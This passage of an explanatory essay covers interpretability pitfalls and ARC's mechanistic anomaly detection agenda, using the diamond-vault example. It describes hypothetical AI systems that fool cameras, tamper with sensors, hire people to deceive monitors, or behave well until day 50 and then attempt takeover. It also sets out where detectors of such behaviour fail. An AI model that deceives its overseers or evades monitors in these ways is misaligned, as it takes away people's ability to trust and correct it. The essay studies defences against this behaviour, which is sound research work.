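Méloux and colleagues tied each variable to particular neurons. Distributed alignment search usually allows any rotation of the activations, and the definition of causal abstraction allows φ to be more complex still. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then under their assumptions any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, which makes the test meaningless.

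The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. One is that different inputs always produce different activations, so the activations at each layer identify the input. The other is that for each possible answer, some setting of the activations at that layer produces it. An unrestricted φ can then work like a lookup table. From the swapped coordinates it can identify the base and the source, find the answer that the algorithm would give, and return activations that make the network give that answer. The result is a perfect IIA, but φ has done the algorithm's work. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that the network solves the task, and that it has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.)

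A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried training one for Pythia, a family of language models, on a task called indirect object identification. After a sentence about Juana and Kristi finding a mango, the model should complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names, and uses it to choose the name that hasn't been repeated.

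With a flexible neural network as φ, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models with random parameters. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, learned to do the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before that step. Linear maps came close to that only when the model had finished training.

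Sutter and colleagues measured these scores on examples they hadn't used to train φ, so ordinary held-out data didn't expose the problem. But the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that weren't in φ's training sentences. A researcher who tested only on new sentences with the same names would have concluded that an untrained network identifies indirect objects.

### Patches that open an unused pathway

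A linear map can mislead too, even when it picks out a single direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example with a network of three neurons. For an input *x*, the neurons' activations are (x, 0, x). The network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its output is *x*.

Only the third neuron carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the direction halfway between the first two neurons raises the sum of their activations from 1 to 5 while keeping their difference at 1, which gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

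The patch changes the output exactly as replacing the input would, although the third neuron, which normally carries the signal, keeps its old value. The first neuron supplies the difference between the inputs, and the second supplies the effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because the patch uses a pathway that is dormant when the network runs normally.

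They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object task. They searched for a direction that carries the position of the names, first in one of the model's MLP layers (blocks of neurons between the attention layers) and then in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer contributed little to the task.

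| Patched activations | Fall in the right name's lead | Answers switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the relevant later attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

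A fall of more than 100% means the wrong name overtakes the right one on average. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of the right name's lead. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later layers. If the model normally used the direction, removing an inactive part shouldn't have made so much difference. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under a similar check, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses it.

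Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They argue that an intervention on the MLP layer that switches only 4% of answers has found nothing, so there is no false discovery to explain. They also object to measuring the fall in the right name's lead. A model whose probability for the right name goes from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half of its lead by this measure but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues respond that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components that each remove half of the lead could together change the answer.

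Wu and colleagues also try the check on the three-neuron network and report that the third neuron, which plainly carries the signal, fails it. In their calculation, removing the inactive part of the direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. They get this result because they don't rescale the remaining part to length 1, which Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires. With rescaling, the patch has its full effect and the output is 5. But the misleading direction also passes the corrected check, because only one direction affects the output in a network with a single output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the check is a good one.

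The two groups' measurements in GPT-2 are close. Wu and colleagues got an IIA of 4% in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream. The groups disagree mostly about what to call the weak result. For the farmer, this means that a patch can change the detector's answer through a route that ordinary photographs never use. Before concluding that the detector relies on a feature, the farmer should also check that the feature's normal variation affects the answer.

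### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify a network before explaining it, and the simplified version can fail to match the original on new inputs even if the explanation describes the simplified version correctly. The clearest demonstration is *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), in which Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models to predict which bracket should close next. The training data were 200,000 strings of balanced brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to 10 levels of nesting.

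Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors that determine which earlier brackets a model attends to, keeping only the directions in which those vectors varied most across 1,000 training strings. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On unfamiliar patterns the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers, so someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original handled those patterns.

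Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. It made the model attend to one earlier bracket at a time instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger code-completion models when they tested them on programming languages that weren't in the training data.

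These experiments are from 2023 and the bracket models had only two layers, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current systems. But the pattern has persisted in other methods. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed on new names in 2025, and Joshi and colleagues still list the brittleness of circuits under distribution shift as one of the field's recurring problems.

### How far the remedies narrow the choice

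Defenders of causal methods have several answers, the simplest of which is to restrict the mapping. A linear φ can't act as a lookup table, and the Pythia results suggest that this restriction helps, since the IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's actual ability. Sutter and colleagues tend to read this as support for linear maps but admit that they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so the maps may be performing part of the task themselves.

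Restricting the mapping rules out many spurious explanations, but it doesn't leave just one. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect mappings with variables tied to neurons and no learned rotation. The restriction also doesn't distinguish "bird" from "water", since either could correspond to a simple direction.

Researchers can also test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. It is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they remove everything else. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* develops statistical tests of related criteria, including whether a circuit contains unnecessary parts, and applies them to six circuits from earlier research. Removing 20% of the connections in two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

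Such tests can rule out explanations that include too much or too little. They would also have exposed part of the problem with XOR, where each of the 85 circuits was sufficient but the network presumably didn't need many of them. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. But if a bird detector relies on water, its water feature will pass both tests on the training photographs.

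The remedy that directly addresses the farmer's question is to test inputs on which the rival features differ. Wu and colleagues insist on testing a mapping with examples that don't overlap with those used to train it, and criticise one of Makelov and colleagues' experiments for learning a direction from a single pair of facts. Sutter and colleagues' change of names shows that the test examples may also need to differ in kind from the training examples. In the bird table, testing a goose in a dry field rules out two of the four features, and testing a woodpecker beside a lake rules out one of the remaining two.

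The number of rival features grows as the farmer thinks of more properties that might matter. Suppose that water birds in the training photographs always come with water, an open horizon and a long-distance shot, and that land birds come with none of these. Together with the type of bird, that makes four yes-or-no properties, which have 16 combinations. Training covers only two of them. A feature could be on or off for each of the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 features fit the training data. Each new combination that the farmer tests halves the number of features that still fit.

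Under the stronger assumption that the feature is a weighted sum of the four properties, three well-chosen photographs would be enough to work out all the weights. But restricting φ to linear maps doesn't justify that assumption, because the network's earlier layers can combine the properties in complicated ways before φ is applied.

The farmer also has to think of the right properties to test. A farmer who has ruled out water, horizons and distance could still have a detector that responds to the overcast skies common at the coast. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges a similar limitation of causal abstraction, which is that researchers have to choose which hypotheses to test and may miss the real structure if they choose badly.

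## Testing whether an output arises for the normal reason

Someone has to think of overcast skies before anyone can test whether the bird detector responds to them. Another approach doesn't require a list of rival properties. The farmer would collect photographs on which the detector answers "water bird" for acceptable reasons, and explain how the detector reaches that answer. Each time the detector answers "water bird" in the field, the farmer would check whether the same explanation applies. If it doesn't, the answer is suspect, whatever the cause.

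The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on AI alignment theory, proposed this approach in 2022. ARC was considering a harder case than the bird example, one where people can't settle a doubtful answer by looking.

### The diamond in the vault

Suppose several cameras film a diamond in a vault. A machine learning model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour if the vault's defences follow a given plan. The owner runs the model on many plans and picks one where the predicted video shows the diamond still in place.

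This works as long as the diamond is in the vault whenever the video shows it there. But the video would look the same if a thief took the diamond and left a good fake, or put a picture of it in front of each camera. If the owner searches through enough plans, the search may well find one that leads to such a result, and the predicted video wouldn't reveal the problem. The intended concept is the diamond's presence in the vault, and its appearance on camera is a proxy, as water was for the bird detector.

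To predict the video of a successful heist, the model presumably has to infer what the thief does. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report information like this, which it uses internally but doesn't output.

Training the model to answer a second question, "Is the diamond still there?", could produce an output that reports where the diamond is or one that reports what a person watching the video would believe. Both would fit the training labels, which would have to come from people watching the video. ARC calls the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator. They give different answers only when someone has fooled the cameras, and people can't label those cases correctly.

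### Looking for a change of mechanism

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), in which Paul Christiano describes joint work with Mark Xu, suggests a way around the missing labels:

1. Collect a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on video because it really is in the vault.
2. Explain why the model predicts a diamond in these cases, using only its weights and the properties of the inputs.
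3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, check whether that explanation still applies.

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) tests whether an output arises for the normal reason. It relies on the fact that a diamond on video is a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels have to fit together, the views from different cameras have to match, and the stone has to look the same from one frame to the next. Something in the model's calculation must produce this regularity.

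Christiano wants a mechanistic explanation of why the model predicts stable diamonds, one that follows the model's calculation. In a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that the diamond's atoms keep their arrangement, so light reflects off them in the same way from frame to frame. What he calls a teleological explanation would be that training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds are stable. That doesn't help here, because training would also reward the model for accurately predicting the video from a hacked camera.

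Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames. The video doesn't change, but the atoms did not keep their arrangement, so the explanation doesn't apply. It also doesn't apply if the thief feeds a recording to the cameras, since the light in the video no longer comes from the diamond. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the test. Atoms normally stay put because small disturbances don't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything looking the same. He suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define that action as not stealing it.

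The general form of the problem doesn't mention diamonds. Let *f* be a function that turns an input into a number, such as how strongly the model's predicted video shows a diamond. Let *D* be the trusted set and E[f] the average of *f* over it. For a new input x\*, the question is how much of the deviation

f(x\*) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that normally make *f* vary on *D*, and how much comes from new ones.

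For example, suppose *f* is the sum of two internal quantities, *A* and *B*. On the trusted set, *A* varies around an average of 2 and *B* is always 0, so E[f] = 2. On a new input, *A* is 3 and *B* is 4, so *f* is 7. *A* accounts for 1 of the deviation of 5 and *B* for the other 4, so the normal reasons explain only a fifth of it.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while MAD looks for inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even though the inputs themselves may look ordinary. Xu gave an example in a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts an AI safety research podcast. If a system that has learned to add is given larger numbers than it saw in training, the input is new but the method is the same, so MAD should not flag it.

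Filan described an AI system that behaves well until day 50 and then tries to take over, where training covers only the first 40 days. Xu answered that any explanation of the good behaviour has to include the step "the system checks whether it is before day 50, and the answer is always yes". On day 50 the answer is no, so that step fails and the detector can raise an alarm even if nobody knows what the system is about to do.

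### Explanations that nobody has to understand

ARC wants a heuristic argument that a large network will predict stable diamonds, and doesn't expect anyone to prove this. A heuristic argument is a chain of estimates that treats quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them. It can be wrong, and new information can overturn it.

ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) works through a small example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes step by step according to fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that, in empty space, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal.

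Imagine scientists who can't see the grid but have two sensors, A and B, 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether its own cell is alive, and each fires on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.1% × 0.1% = 0.0001% of steps. In fact, this happens on 0.01% of steps, a hundred times as often. The scientists train a model that reproduces the readings. Suppose the model works by filling a grid at random, with 10% of cells alive, and running the rules.

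The simplest heuristic argument treats every cell as independent, so it predicts no relation between the sensors and doesn't explain the pattern. A better argument connects the sensors through gliders. The chance that the random starting grid contains a glider at a given position is about 0.004%, and the path ahead of it is probably clear. If it is, the rules will take the glider past A and then, 100 steps later, past B. This gives an estimate of 0.004%, which is 40 times the first estimate but still less than half the true rate.

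The improved argument also provides a test. The next time B fires 100 steps after A, a program can check inside the model whether there was a glider and whether its path was clear. If both are true, the argument covers this case. If not, the sensors fired by coincidence or for some other reason.

Neither the program nor any person needs to identify the five cells as an object. *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection* (Jenner, 2024) points out that MAD resembles mechanistic interpretability but doesn't require human understanding. For a neural network, the explanation could be an enormous list of unnamed features and connections. The detector would raise an alarm whenever something not on the list made an important difference to the output.

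This avoids one of the weakest steps in interpretability, in which a person looks at a few examples and decides that a feature means "water bird". The human judgment goes into the trusted set instead. People have to be confident that the diamond was really in the vault in almost all of those cases. (Even then, the explanation might go on applying in a case where the diamond is gone, which is a separate problem.)

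The larger problem is that ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation when it made the proposal. Christiano mentions causal scrubbing as another possible way to define one. He also says finding explanations for large models is quite difficult and quite possibly impossible.

### Choosing which reasons to trust

A full explanation would contain many reasons why the diamond appears on video, some of which might be bad. Even if nobody tampered with a camera in the trusted set, the model may assign tampering a small probability there, and a full explanation would include that possibility. The owner can't just delete the bad reasons, because the explanation doesn't label them.

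ARC proposes to use their size. Suppose the owner has prepared the trusted set carefully enough to be sure that all the bad reasons together account for no more than a fraction ε of the diamond's appearances. The good reasons must then account for at least 1 − ε. If there are *N* separate reasons with probabilities p₁, …, p_N, a set *S* of them is "plausibly good" when

Σ p_k (over the reasons in S) ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + … + p_N)

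Any plausibly good set could be the complete set of good reasons. For each new prediction, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of it, and flags the prediction if that set fails to explain it.

The rule is simple when a single reason produces the prediction. A set can fail to explain the prediction only if it leaves out that reason, and the largest such set includes everything else. The rule therefore raises an alarm exactly when that reason accounts for no more than ε of the total.

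Take ε = 0.001 and imagine two vaults. At the busy vault, thieves often come and the defences stop them. At the quiet vault, they hardly ever come. When the diamond appears on video, the probabilities of the possible reasons are:

| Reason | Busy vault | Quiet vault |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 0.9000 | 0.9994 |
| Someone tried and the defences stopped them | 0.0999 | 0.0005 |
| Someone tampered with the cameras | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

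Leaving out a reason gives these totals for the other two:

| Reason left out | Busy vault | Quiet vault |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0.1000 | 0.0006 |
| Stopped theft | 0.9001 | 0.9995 |
| Tampering | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

A set must total at least 0.999 to be plausibly good. At the busy vault, only the set without tampering reaches this total, so, as the owner wants, the rule raises an alarm for tampering but not for a stopped theft. At the quiet vault, the set without stopped thefts also reaches 0.999, so the rule raises an alarm for both.

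A smaller ε would fix this case. With ε = 0.0002, the quiet vault's rule would raise an alarm for tampering (0.0001) but not for a stopped theft (0.0005). However, the owner would need to know roughly how common tampering is, and guessing too low is dangerous. With ε = 0.00005, a set would need a total of 0.99995, and the set without tampering falls short, so the rule would accept tampering as normal. A cautious owner will therefore err towards a large ε and tolerate more false alarms.

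The rule also depends on how finely someone may split an explanation. Every new video has some property that was rare in the trusted set, such as a particular scratch on the vault door. Suppose someone splits the argument that atoms stay put into one version for doors with that scratch and another for doors without it. The version for doors without it explains nearly all of the trusted set but not the new video, so the rule would trigger an alarm. Similar splits would trigger an alarm for any input. ARC hopes to prevent this by starting with one explanation and considering only its parts. If that explanation never mentions scratches, nobody can split it by whether the door has one.

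### False alarms when conditions change

On inputs like those in the trusted set, false alarms are fairly easy to limit. Each reason that triggers an alarm accounts for at most ε of the total, so *N* reasons can trigger alarms on at most a fraction *N*ε of predictions. With three reasons and ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.3%. The limit becomes useless when there are very many reasons. Christiano imagines a billion equally common reasons and an ε of one in a billion. Leaving out any single reason then still gives a plausibly good set, so every prediction would trigger an alarm. He considers such problems manageable, because the owner can reduce ε or choose plans whose reasons are closer to the usual mix.

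Xu similarly argues that, given a million trusted examples, a detector that flags everything it hasn't seen before will flag only about one in a million new inputs, provided they come from the same distribution as the trusted examples.

A shift in inputs can cause many more false alarms. Suppose the owner builds the explanation at the quiet vault, and thieves then become as common there as at the busy one, while the defences work perfectly and the rate of tampering doesn't change. Before the shift, the alarm went off for 0.06% of the predictions that showed a diamond, and one alarm in six was for real tampering. After it, the alarm goes off for 10% of them, and only one alarm in a thousand is for real tampering.

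Stopped thefts are about 200 times as common as they were, so false alarms are too, although nothing has gone wrong with the model. If the trusted set had contained no thefts, the rule would raise an alarm for every stopped theft, however small the owner made ε. The first effect of distribution shift on the method is therefore that the detector cannot distinguish a harmless event that was rare or absent in the trusted set from a harmful one.

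The same thing happens in the Game of Life with a glider gun, a rare structure that keeps producing gliders. If a gun forms by chance, each of its gliders passes A and then B just as any other glider would. But the explanation includes the step in which gliders appear at random in the starting grid, and the gun's gliders don't arise that way. ARC concedes that the method would flag them as anomalies, even though the scientists wanted to know whether they were gliders.

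Filan asked Xu whether any definition of "the same mechanism" could distinguish a harmless response to a new situation from an attempt to take over. His example was a recent coup attempt in Russia that had collapsed within about a day. Xu expected that an AI journalist could report on the coup using the same methods it used for other news, and that an alarm would be appropriate if it started making up the story. Filan replied that an AI system in charge of the Russian army would face a kind of problem it had never had to think about. We could describe its reasoning abstractly enough that its response still counts as normal, but the same description would also count it as normal when a system that has always been waiting for a chance to take over finally does so. Xu accepted that this was a serious objection.

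Vaniver, commenting on Christiano's post, doubted the method's value for new tasks such as designing a cancer drug, since no earlier drug cured the patient for "the normal reason". Christiano answered that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason but needn't *stay healthy* for that reason. This distinction seems right, but the selection rule can't make it because the rule applies to the whole chain of events that leads to the picture.

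Christiano thinks the method would be worth having even with these false alarms. To guard against a system that turns against its users after training, people could examine every unusual case more closely. Whether this works depends on how many cases there are and whether people can judge them. At the vault, the owner would have to examine about a thousand alarms to find one case of tampering, and would have no labels to help if all the cameras showed a diamond.

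### Adding a second sensor

As a remedy, ARC proposes identifying the point in the chain that people care about. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate that reports its weight. Normally, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the same diamond. The diamond being safe is their latest common cause, the last event the two chains share before one leads to the camera and the other to the plate.

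A theft that never happens and a theft that the defences stop both lead to a safe diamond, and from there to both sensors. Tampering reaches the sensors without passing through a safe diamond. To make use of this, ARC adds a condition to the selection rule. A candidate set of reasons must now do the following:

- explain at least 1 − ε of the cases in the trusted set where both sensors show a diamond
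- explain why the camera shows a diamond on the new input
- explain why the plate shows a diamond on the new input

There is an alarm if some set meets all these conditions without explaining why the two sensors *agree* on the new input.

Suppose the defences stop a theft at the quiet vault today. Under the original rule, a set could leave out the defences because they hardly mattered in the trusted set. Now it must include them, because otherwise it wouldn't explain why the camera shows a diamond today. It must also include the link from a safe diamond to agreement between the sensors, since that link accounts for nearly all the agreement in the trusted set. With both, the set also explains today's agreement, so there is no alarm.

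When a thief tampers with the sensors, a set of facts can explain each reading by including "the thief altered the camera" and "the thief altered the plate" separately. But the set can leave out the link from a single thief to the sensors agreeing, because that link contributed almost nothing in the trusted set. The agreement then remains unexplained, and the alarm goes off.

The same idea might work for the glider gun, whose gliders are a common cause of both sensor readings in the usual way. If one glider set off sensor A and another set off sensor B, the readings would have no common cause of that sort, and the method should raise an alarm.

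It's unclear whether anyone can turn this into a working procedure. Agreement between two sensors is a pattern across many cases, and ARC acknowledges that it isn't obvious what it means to explain a correlation in a single case. ARC thinks the idea makes sense for one simple type of heuristic argument but isn't sure about others. The vault example may also make the remedy look easier than it is. If the camera and the plate send their readings to the same computer, a thief could alter both by hacking it, which would make the two false readings harder to treat as separate facts.

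### Nanobots and half-finished tampering

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the plan. Matolcsi (2025) explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a series of posts that ARC has recommended. He warns that he never fully understood Christiano's and Xu's thinking and may have misrepresented parts of it.

His objection to MAD is a more extreme version of the stopped theft. Suppose nothing in the trusted set involved nanobots. A thief sends in a swarm of them to steal the diamond, and the AI system defending the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond drops back into place before it leaves the vault. The question is whether it stayed there for the usual reason.

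Matolcsi doubts that any boundary would put camera tampering on one side and both this episode and every quiet night in the trusted set on the other. His colleagues agreed that something as strange as nanobots would probably cause a false alarm if the method relied on examples alone, but they disagreed with him about how strange an event had to be to cause one. Matolcsi suspected that a thief with a slightly different drill would be enough. He admits that the disagreement may not mean much, since nobody has an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

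By the time he left, ARC had another idea for distinguishing tampering from honest defence, which he thinks grew out of the two-sensor remedy. It relies on tampering being fragile. If someone does only half the work needed to fool the sensors, their readings will conflict.

Suppose a plan fools two cameras by altering each of them separately. If the owner deletes one of these actions and asks the model what would happen, it will predict that one camera shows a diamond and the other an empty stand. Suppose another plan actually protects the diamond, by locking the door and sounding an alarm. If the owner deletes the action that locks the door, the thief may get the diamond, but then both cameras will show that it's gone. So the owner could delete different parts of a plan and reject the plan if the predicted videos ever disagree with each other.

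Matolcsi thinks this is clever and might be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. The least serious is the amount of computation, since a plan with 20 actions has 2²⁰ (about a million) subsets, though he expects that an efficient search could avoid trying them all. He also can't see what the idea has to do with heuristic arguments, because if plans were written in English, the owner could delete half the sentences and rerun the model without explaining anything.

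Tampering might also not be fragile. An AI system could hire people to fool the cameras, or build another AI system to do it. If part of that plan were deleted, probably either nobody would be hired or the whole scheme would go ahead, and the video would be consistent in both cases. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation rather than parts of the plan, such as the step in which the hired people alter the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work. The explanation of an honest defence presumably relies on gravity staying constant, and he has no idea whether the predicted video would remain consistent if someone deleted that assumption.

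Matolcsi's last doubt is also about false alarms. Suppose the thief tries to steal the diamond and fool the cameras, and the defending system protects both the diamond and every camera. If the owner deletes half of the defender's actions, the thief tampers with half of the cameras and the predicted video is inconsistent. The test would then reject an honest plan because of tampering by the thief, not the defender. He reports that ARC recognised this weakness and had no solution. The weakness is damaging because camera tampering by a thief is exactly what the owner is worried about.

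### Whether the mechanisms can always be told apart

All these versions of MAD assume that if tampering and honest defence work differently inside the model, someone can find a reasonably fast way to tell which produced a given prediction. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* tests that assumption with an example from number theory.

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime. It takes a smaller number *a*, calculates the remainder when aⁿ is divided by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes for any choice of *a*, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

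Primes and Carmichael numbers pass because both satisfy the same condition: for every prime *p* that divides *n*, *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1. If *n* is prime, the only such *p* is *n* itself, so the condition is trivially true. For 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, the condition requires 2, 10 and 16 all to divide 560, which they do by coincidence.

A randomly chosen number that passes the Fermat primality test is almost certainly prime. But a computer search for numbers that pass the test and also have some property that is rare among primes may find a Carmichael number, which passes despite being composite. Similarly, a randomly chosen plan is unlikely to fool every camera, but a search for plans whose predicted video looks good may find one that does.

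Better tests than the Fermat test can separate primes from Carmichael numbers. ARC is worried because people knew the Fermat test long before they had those tests, and nobody has an automatic way of deriving the better tests from it. Similarly, training might produce a model that predicts tampered video accurately without giving anyone a practical way to recognise the tampering.

ARC knows of no example in which two clearly different mechanisms are impossible to tell apart efficiently. But the post gives only about a 20% chance that a formal version of the assumption is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. If the assumption is false, neither MAD nor interpretability can solve the problem by itself. A person might understand in general how the model works and still be unable to tell whether a particular video shows a real diamond.

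### What ARC has published since

ARC has not published a working version of MAD. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC researcher Michael Winer describes it as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has stated the hope behind MAD as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and that he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. Some of his colleagues are more optimistic. *MAD Agenda*, a separate research proposal, does offer mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would be progress, but it is still far from a method.

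ARC now concentrates on the earlier step of finding explanations. Much of its recent work tries to estimate a network's average output from its weights, instead of running the network on a sample of inputs and assuming the rest are similar. Winer says that ARC's best method does this more efficiently than sampling for one simple type of network, on average over random settings of the weights. A trained network has much more structure than a random one, and he acknowledges that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to describe and use such structure.

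ARC has made some progress on what an explanation should cover. Matolcsi had worried that ARC would have to accept some facts about a network without explaining them, such as a chess program's treating a queen as worth nine pawns, and that nothing would then stop it from also accepting "the model always behaves nicely" as a basic fact. In a 2026 reply, Christiano says that ARC has dropped the idea of accepting such unexplained facts. It now aims to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to take only facts about the outside world from data. He grants that this makes the plan look much more ambitious. Another reply from ARC's side lists false alarms in MAD among the objections that worry its author most.

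Christiano now runs ARC again. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still expects that good explanations would let people train models based on *why* a diamond appears on camera, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because it may not be able to find such explanations.

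## How an explanation can hold while the intended concept fails

If ARC did find good explanations, the owner of the vault could try to use one as a certificate. The argument would run like this:

1. In the trusted set, the diamond appears on video only when it really is in the vault.
2. A mechanistic explanation captures why the model predicts a diamond in those cases.
3. The same explanation covers the model's prediction for a new plan.
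4. Therefore, under the new plan, the diamond will really be in the vault.

The farmer could make the same argument by replacing the diamond on video with the answer "water bird" and the diamond in the vault with an actual water bird.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a detector relies entirely on water, and in the trusted photographs every water bird is over water and every land bird is over land. The detector answers "water bird" in the trusted set only when there is one, so premise 1 is true. "The background is water, and the water feature drives the answer" is a correct explanation, so premise 2 is true. A woodpecker beside a lake gets the answer "water bird" for the same reason, so premise 3 is true even though the picture contains no water bird.

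Let *A*(x) be 1 if the explanation applies to input *x*, and let *c*(x) be 1 if the intended concept holds there. We know from the premises that *A* and *c* are both 1 in the trusted cases and that *A* is 1 for the new input. To conclude that *c* is also 1 for the new input, we need to know that *c*(x) = 1 whenever *A*(x) = 1, including on untested inputs. The argument therefore has to assume that the concept holds wherever the explanation applies, which is the kind of thing the farmer wanted it to prove.

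### How secure the premises are

The premises aren't easy to establish either. In the interview with Filan (2023), Xu asked how anyone would know that a trusted set is clean if the AI system is always trying to make it look as though the diamond is there. He suggested comparing the system with an untrained one, whose random actions couldn't fool every sensor. If diamonds appear on camera for the same reason under both systems, the trained one probably isn't tampering. Xu admitted that he didn't fully understand this part of the problem.

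A trusted set also goes out of date. If the owner adds a sixth camera, Xu expects the method to ignore it until the owner has used the first five to check new cases that include it and added those cases to the trusted set. An owner who replaced all the cameras at once, without knowing how the new ones worked, would have nothing to check the new cases against.

Premise 2 needs a definition of an explanation. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, write the starting point of a heuristic argument, that two quantities *X* and *Y* are unrelated, as

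E[XY] = E[X] E[Y]

Xu gave an example in which a camera and a scale each detect a diamond half the time. If their readings, X and Y, were independent, both would detect one 25% of the time, but they both do so 50% of the time. A single variable *z* that equals 1 half the time and switches both sensors on would explain the difference, since E[XY] is then E[z], or 0.5. However, this calculation works whatever *z* represents, which could be the presence of a diamond or of anything that looks and weighs the same.

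Someone also has to find such explanations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he gives less than even odds that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon itself. People can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but they can't work out the rate by analysing the model.

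Premise 3 requires someone or something to judge whether the explanation applies. Charlie Steiner, commenting on ARC's 2022 proposal, worried that this would take a second AI system, and then a third to check the second. Christiano replied that the method needs no second system, because finding an explanation is a search problem in which a program can check a proposed answer. This would remove the need for a chain of AI checkers, but only once the program has a precise definition to check against.

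### Kumar's objection

Even if all three premises hold, the inference to the conclusion is still questionable. The AI safety researcher Ramana Kumar raised this objection in the same discussion, using two explanations of the trusted cases.

He calls the ordinary account φ. According to φ, there was a diamond in the vault, the cameras worked, and the model is a good predictor that represents the world roughly as people do. It leaves out most of how the model works. The mechanistic explanation, π, traces how the weights turn these inputs into predictions of a diamond, using whatever abstractions suit that network. It describes circuits in detail but includes little about real diamonds, although parts of it may look like a model of the world.

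Both accounts hold on the trusted set, but ARC's method checks only π. Kumar's worry is that π might still explain a new prediction after φ has failed. He suggests two ways this could happen:

- The model's "object permanence" was only a stand-in. A group of circuits behaved like object permanence on the training inputs, and they produce the same prediction on a new input where the object hasn't stayed put.
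- The model's diamond-like concept isn't ours. It covers some things that people wouldn't call diamonds if they understood it, and one of these is now in the vault.

Vikrant Varma, another commenter, imagined a very capable robber who deliberately exploits such a mismatch.

Kumar traces the problem to ARC's decision to explain the model only in terms of its weights and inputs. If nobody has to understand the explanation, nobody has to label features, but the explanation also has no built-in connection to what people mean by "diamond". He asked whether ARC was assuming that the explanation would be a world model and that people could recognise it as a good one.

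### Christiano's reply

Christiano didn't assume this. He allowed the model's internals to be arbitrarily strange, as long as they produced the appearance of stable diamonds. He also denied that φ was an explanation in his sense, because a heuristic argument has to show which activations are correlated and why that leads to the predictions, rather than just assert that the predictor works.

His main answer is ARC's selection rule, which doesn't rely on a single explanation. It raises an alarm if any sub-explanation, meaning a selection of the mechanisms in π, accounts for nearly all of the trusted behaviour but not for the new prediction.

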